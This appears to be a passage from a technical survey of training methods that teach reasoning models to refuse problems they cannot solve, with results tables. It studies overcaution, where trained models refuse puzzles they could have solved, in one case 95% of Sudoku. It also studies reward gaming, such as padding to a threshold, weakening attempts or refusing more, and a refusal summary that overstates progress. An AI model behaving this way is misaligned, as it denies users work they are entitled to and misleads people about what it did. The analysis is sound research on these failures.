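A refusal reward has little effect on a model that rarely refuses. Guan and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-8B on the Countdown number puzzle. Their method, CaRL, creates the missing refusals from the model's own failures.

They call plausible-looking but wrong work on a problem beyond the model's ability futile reasoning, and found three kinds on Countdown:

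- Specious reasoning is a coherent-looking derivation with a hidden mistake. It made up 57–68% of cases, depending on difficulty.
- Endless generation is a continuing stream of new attempts with no recognition that they are getting nowhere. It made up 30–40%.
- Degenerate repetition is a loop of identical steps. Its share fell from 13% to 2% as the puzzles got harder.

A minimum length would do little to discourage any of these. Endless generation and repetition easily reach the minimum, and specious reasoning ends in an answer, so the minimum doesn't apply to it.

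CaRL uses the same three-way reward as TIAR. For each wrong answer during training, it also does the following:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the final answer.
2. Replace the answer with an opening such as "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:".
3. Have the model add a short summary of its attempt.
4. Give this new refusal a reward of 0 and add it to the training batch alongside the original failure.

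Suppose a group has four correct answers and 12 wrong ones, and CaRL adds 12 refusals. If GRPO normalises all 28 responses together, each refusal has an advantage of +0.41 and each wrong answer −1.02. With 12 correct answers and four wrong ones, CaRL adds four refusals, each with an advantage of −0.50. The model therefore learns to refuse mainly where it fails more often than it succeeds. Each added refusal follows a complete attempt, so the model learns from examples of trying first, although a quick refusal would earn the same reward of 0.

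Guan and colleagues measured the futile rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals combined. They trained only on Countdown and used Sudoku to test whether the behaviour transferred.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Qwen3-14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, futile rate | 65.5% → 7.0% | 78.6% → 1.0% |
| Countdown, accuracy | 59.7% → 61.0% | 63.3% → 67.3% |
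| Sudoku, futile rate | 89.4% → 43.0% | 80.5% → 36.0% |
| Sudoku, accuracy | 46.9% → 46.3% | 50.8% → 44.9% |

On Countdown, wrong answers nearly disappeared without any loss of accuracy. Transfer to Sudoku was weaker. The 14B model's accuracy on Sudoku fell by 5.9 points, while its refusals rose by about 20 points. If the lost correct answers all became refusals, more than a quarter of the extra refusals were on puzzles the model would otherwise have solved.

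The futile rate has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%. After fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals, the 8B model had a futile rate of 5% on Sudoku, but it refused 95% of the puzzles and solved none.

Without the converted refusals, the 8B model refused almost no Countdown puzzles, but the reward alone lowered the 14B model's futile rate to 23%.

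The refusals did not become longer overall. On Countdown puzzles with eight numbers, the CaRL-trained 8B model averaged 6,156 tokens per response, compared with 7,042 for a version trained with a refusal reward but no converted refusals. The CaRL-trained model also wrote 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and 25% fewer on a set of graduate-level science questions, and lost less than two points of accuracy.

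The reward does not check the summary of progress. In one example, the model had to reach 151, and a solution existed, but the best expression in its visible reasoning gave 89. Its refusal described the closest attempt as having "nearly reached the target". A designer who wants to rely on these summaries would need to check them too, as Abstain-R1 does for explanations of missing premises.

### Stopping when success becomes unlikely

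The methods so far change what the model learns. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit: A Principled Framework for Dynamic Abstention in LLM Reasoning*, leave the model unchanged and stop it from outside. (Guan and colleagues' paper has the same main title.) Let V be the chance that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal r, so continuing to the end earns V on average. The rule is to refuse as soon as:

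V < r

V changes with each token. In a presentation of the paper, Davidov and colleagues use the question "What is half of 24?". After the text "To halve 24: 24", V is 0.83. The model writes a division sign next with probability 0.82, which raises V to 0.95. It writes a multiplication sign with probability 0.18, which lowers V to 0.27. The average of these two values, weighted by probability, is 0.83. With r = 0.4, the rule would stop the response only after the multiplication sign.

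If V is known exactly, this rule never earns less on average than letting every response finish. Davidov and colleagues find that it also does at least as well as a single check at a fixed position, unless responses that look unpromising recover before that position.

That exception matters for premature refusal. Suppose r is 0.4 and V is 0.35, so a model following the rule refuses and earns 0.4. Suppose 200 more tokens would show whether a method works, with a one-in-three chance that V would rise to 0.9 and a two-in-three chance that it would fall to 0.075. A model that continued and refused only in the second case would earn ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.4 ≈ 0.57 on average. The rule makes the model stop too early because V doesn't include the option of refusing later. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal only when the underlying model already answers as well as any model could. For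 weaker models, there is still an argument for finishing a promising test before refusing, but not for writing a set number of tokens.

In practice, they estimate V with a small probe on the model's activations, trained to predict whether each response will end correctly. They tested it on school maths and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, got 16% of the OlympiadBench problems right when it refused none. When the threshold made it refuse 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

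These figures also imply that, out of 100 problems, Phi-3-mini answered about ten and got between six and seven right, down from 16. A designer worried about premature refusal should therefore check how many correct answers remain as well as precision.

The probe ranked responses well even on a dataset it wasn't trained on, but its estimates weren't always accurate probabilities. A good ranking is enough if the designer wants to refuse a chosen share of problems. To refuse whenever the chance of success is below, say, 40%, the designer would first need to correct the estimates against known results.

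Since the model isn't trained on the probe's output, training gives it no incentive to fool the probe. But the rule only cuts the response off, so the user gets no account of what the model tried.

### When trying less raises the refusal reward

All of these methods depend on an estimate of what the model can do, and good estimates require many samples. Measuring 5,000 questions with 16 responses each takes 80,000 responses, and a search agent may run many searches in each one. Reusing GRPO's groups avoids this extra sampling, but the estimates are rough. For a problem with a true solve rate of 25%, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

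An estimate also reflects only the model's ability at the time it was made. Suppose AWA-RL recorded a solve rate of 5% before training, and practice on related questions has since raised it to 40%. With γ = 0.2, refusing still earns 0.45 before the batch correction, so the model earns more by refusing a question it could learn to solve reliably. Group estimates stay current, but the model can change them by refusing more often. The next table shows this for groups of eight on a problem the model solves in 30% of its attempts.

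| Attempts in the group | Average refusal reward, BAPO | Average refusal reward, UnsolvableRL (τ = 0.4, s = 1) | Average adjustment, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.14 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.25 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | +0.40 |

An attempt earns 0.30 on average if errors score 0. Under both BAPO and UnsolvableRL, refusing earns less than that when the group contains seven attempts, but more when it contains only one. BAPO's refusal reward rises because fewer attempts leave fewer chances of a correct answer, and UnsolvableRL's rises because it counts refusals as not correct. More refusals can therefore increase the reward for refusing. BAPO's delay reduces this risk early in training, but its exemption for questions with varied answers offers less protection later, because repeated refusals reduce the variety.

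TIAR's average adjustment doesn't change, because it counts only attempts, but it becomes much noisier. With a single attempt, the adjustment is either +1 or −1.

Less careful attempts would affect all three rewards. If the model stopped checking its work and its solve rate fell from 30% to 10%, TIAR's average adjustment would rise from +0.40 to +0.80. GRPO wouldn't directly reinforce the careless attempts, because they would earn less. But if something else, such as a length penalty, made the model careless, these rewards would encourage it to refuse because it had become less able to solve problems.

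A designer can limit this by measuring solve rates on a separate copy of the model that has to answer, and by keeping the highest rate that any saved version has reached. An apparent loss of ability then can't raise the refusal reward. Each new measurement takes more compute, and lucky samples will make some problems look easier than they are.

On problems the model never solves, these methods give a quick refusal and a thorough one the same reward. This is acceptable if the aim is to avoid wrong answers, but it doesn't teach the model to report useful work. Questions with a missing premise need less estimation, because methods such as Judge-Then-Solve, SURE and Abstain-R1 can reward the model for noticing or naming what is missing.

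### Comparing the options

| Method | What it pays for | How a model could exploit it | Main cost | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort threshold | Refusing after k tokens or searches | Pad until it reaches k | Longer refusals | Large searches, if k counts distinct queries |
| AWA-RL | Refusing questions with a low solve rate before training | Keep refusing questions it could now learn to solve | Many samples per question in advance | Questions of mixed difficulty with known answers |
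| TIAR | Refusing when most attempts in the group fail | Make weaker attempts | Little beyond GRPO's own samples | Problems the model sometimes solves |
| UnsolvableRL | Identifying impossible problems, and refusing when group accuracy is below a target | Refuse more, which lowers group accuracy | Labelled unsolvable problems | Mixtures of impossible and hard problems |
| BAPO | Refusing when no response in the group is correct | Refuse more, which leaves fewer attempts that could succeed | Extra samples and a validation set | Skills that are still improving, such as search |
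| CaRL | Refusing instead of giving a wrong answer | Refuse early, or overstate progress in the summary | A rewritten response for every failure | Hard problems on which the model almost never refuses |
| Stopping by estimated success | Nothing during training; it stops responses that are likely to fail | No incentive unless the model trains on the estimate | A probe and access to activations | Problems where failure becomes visible partway through |
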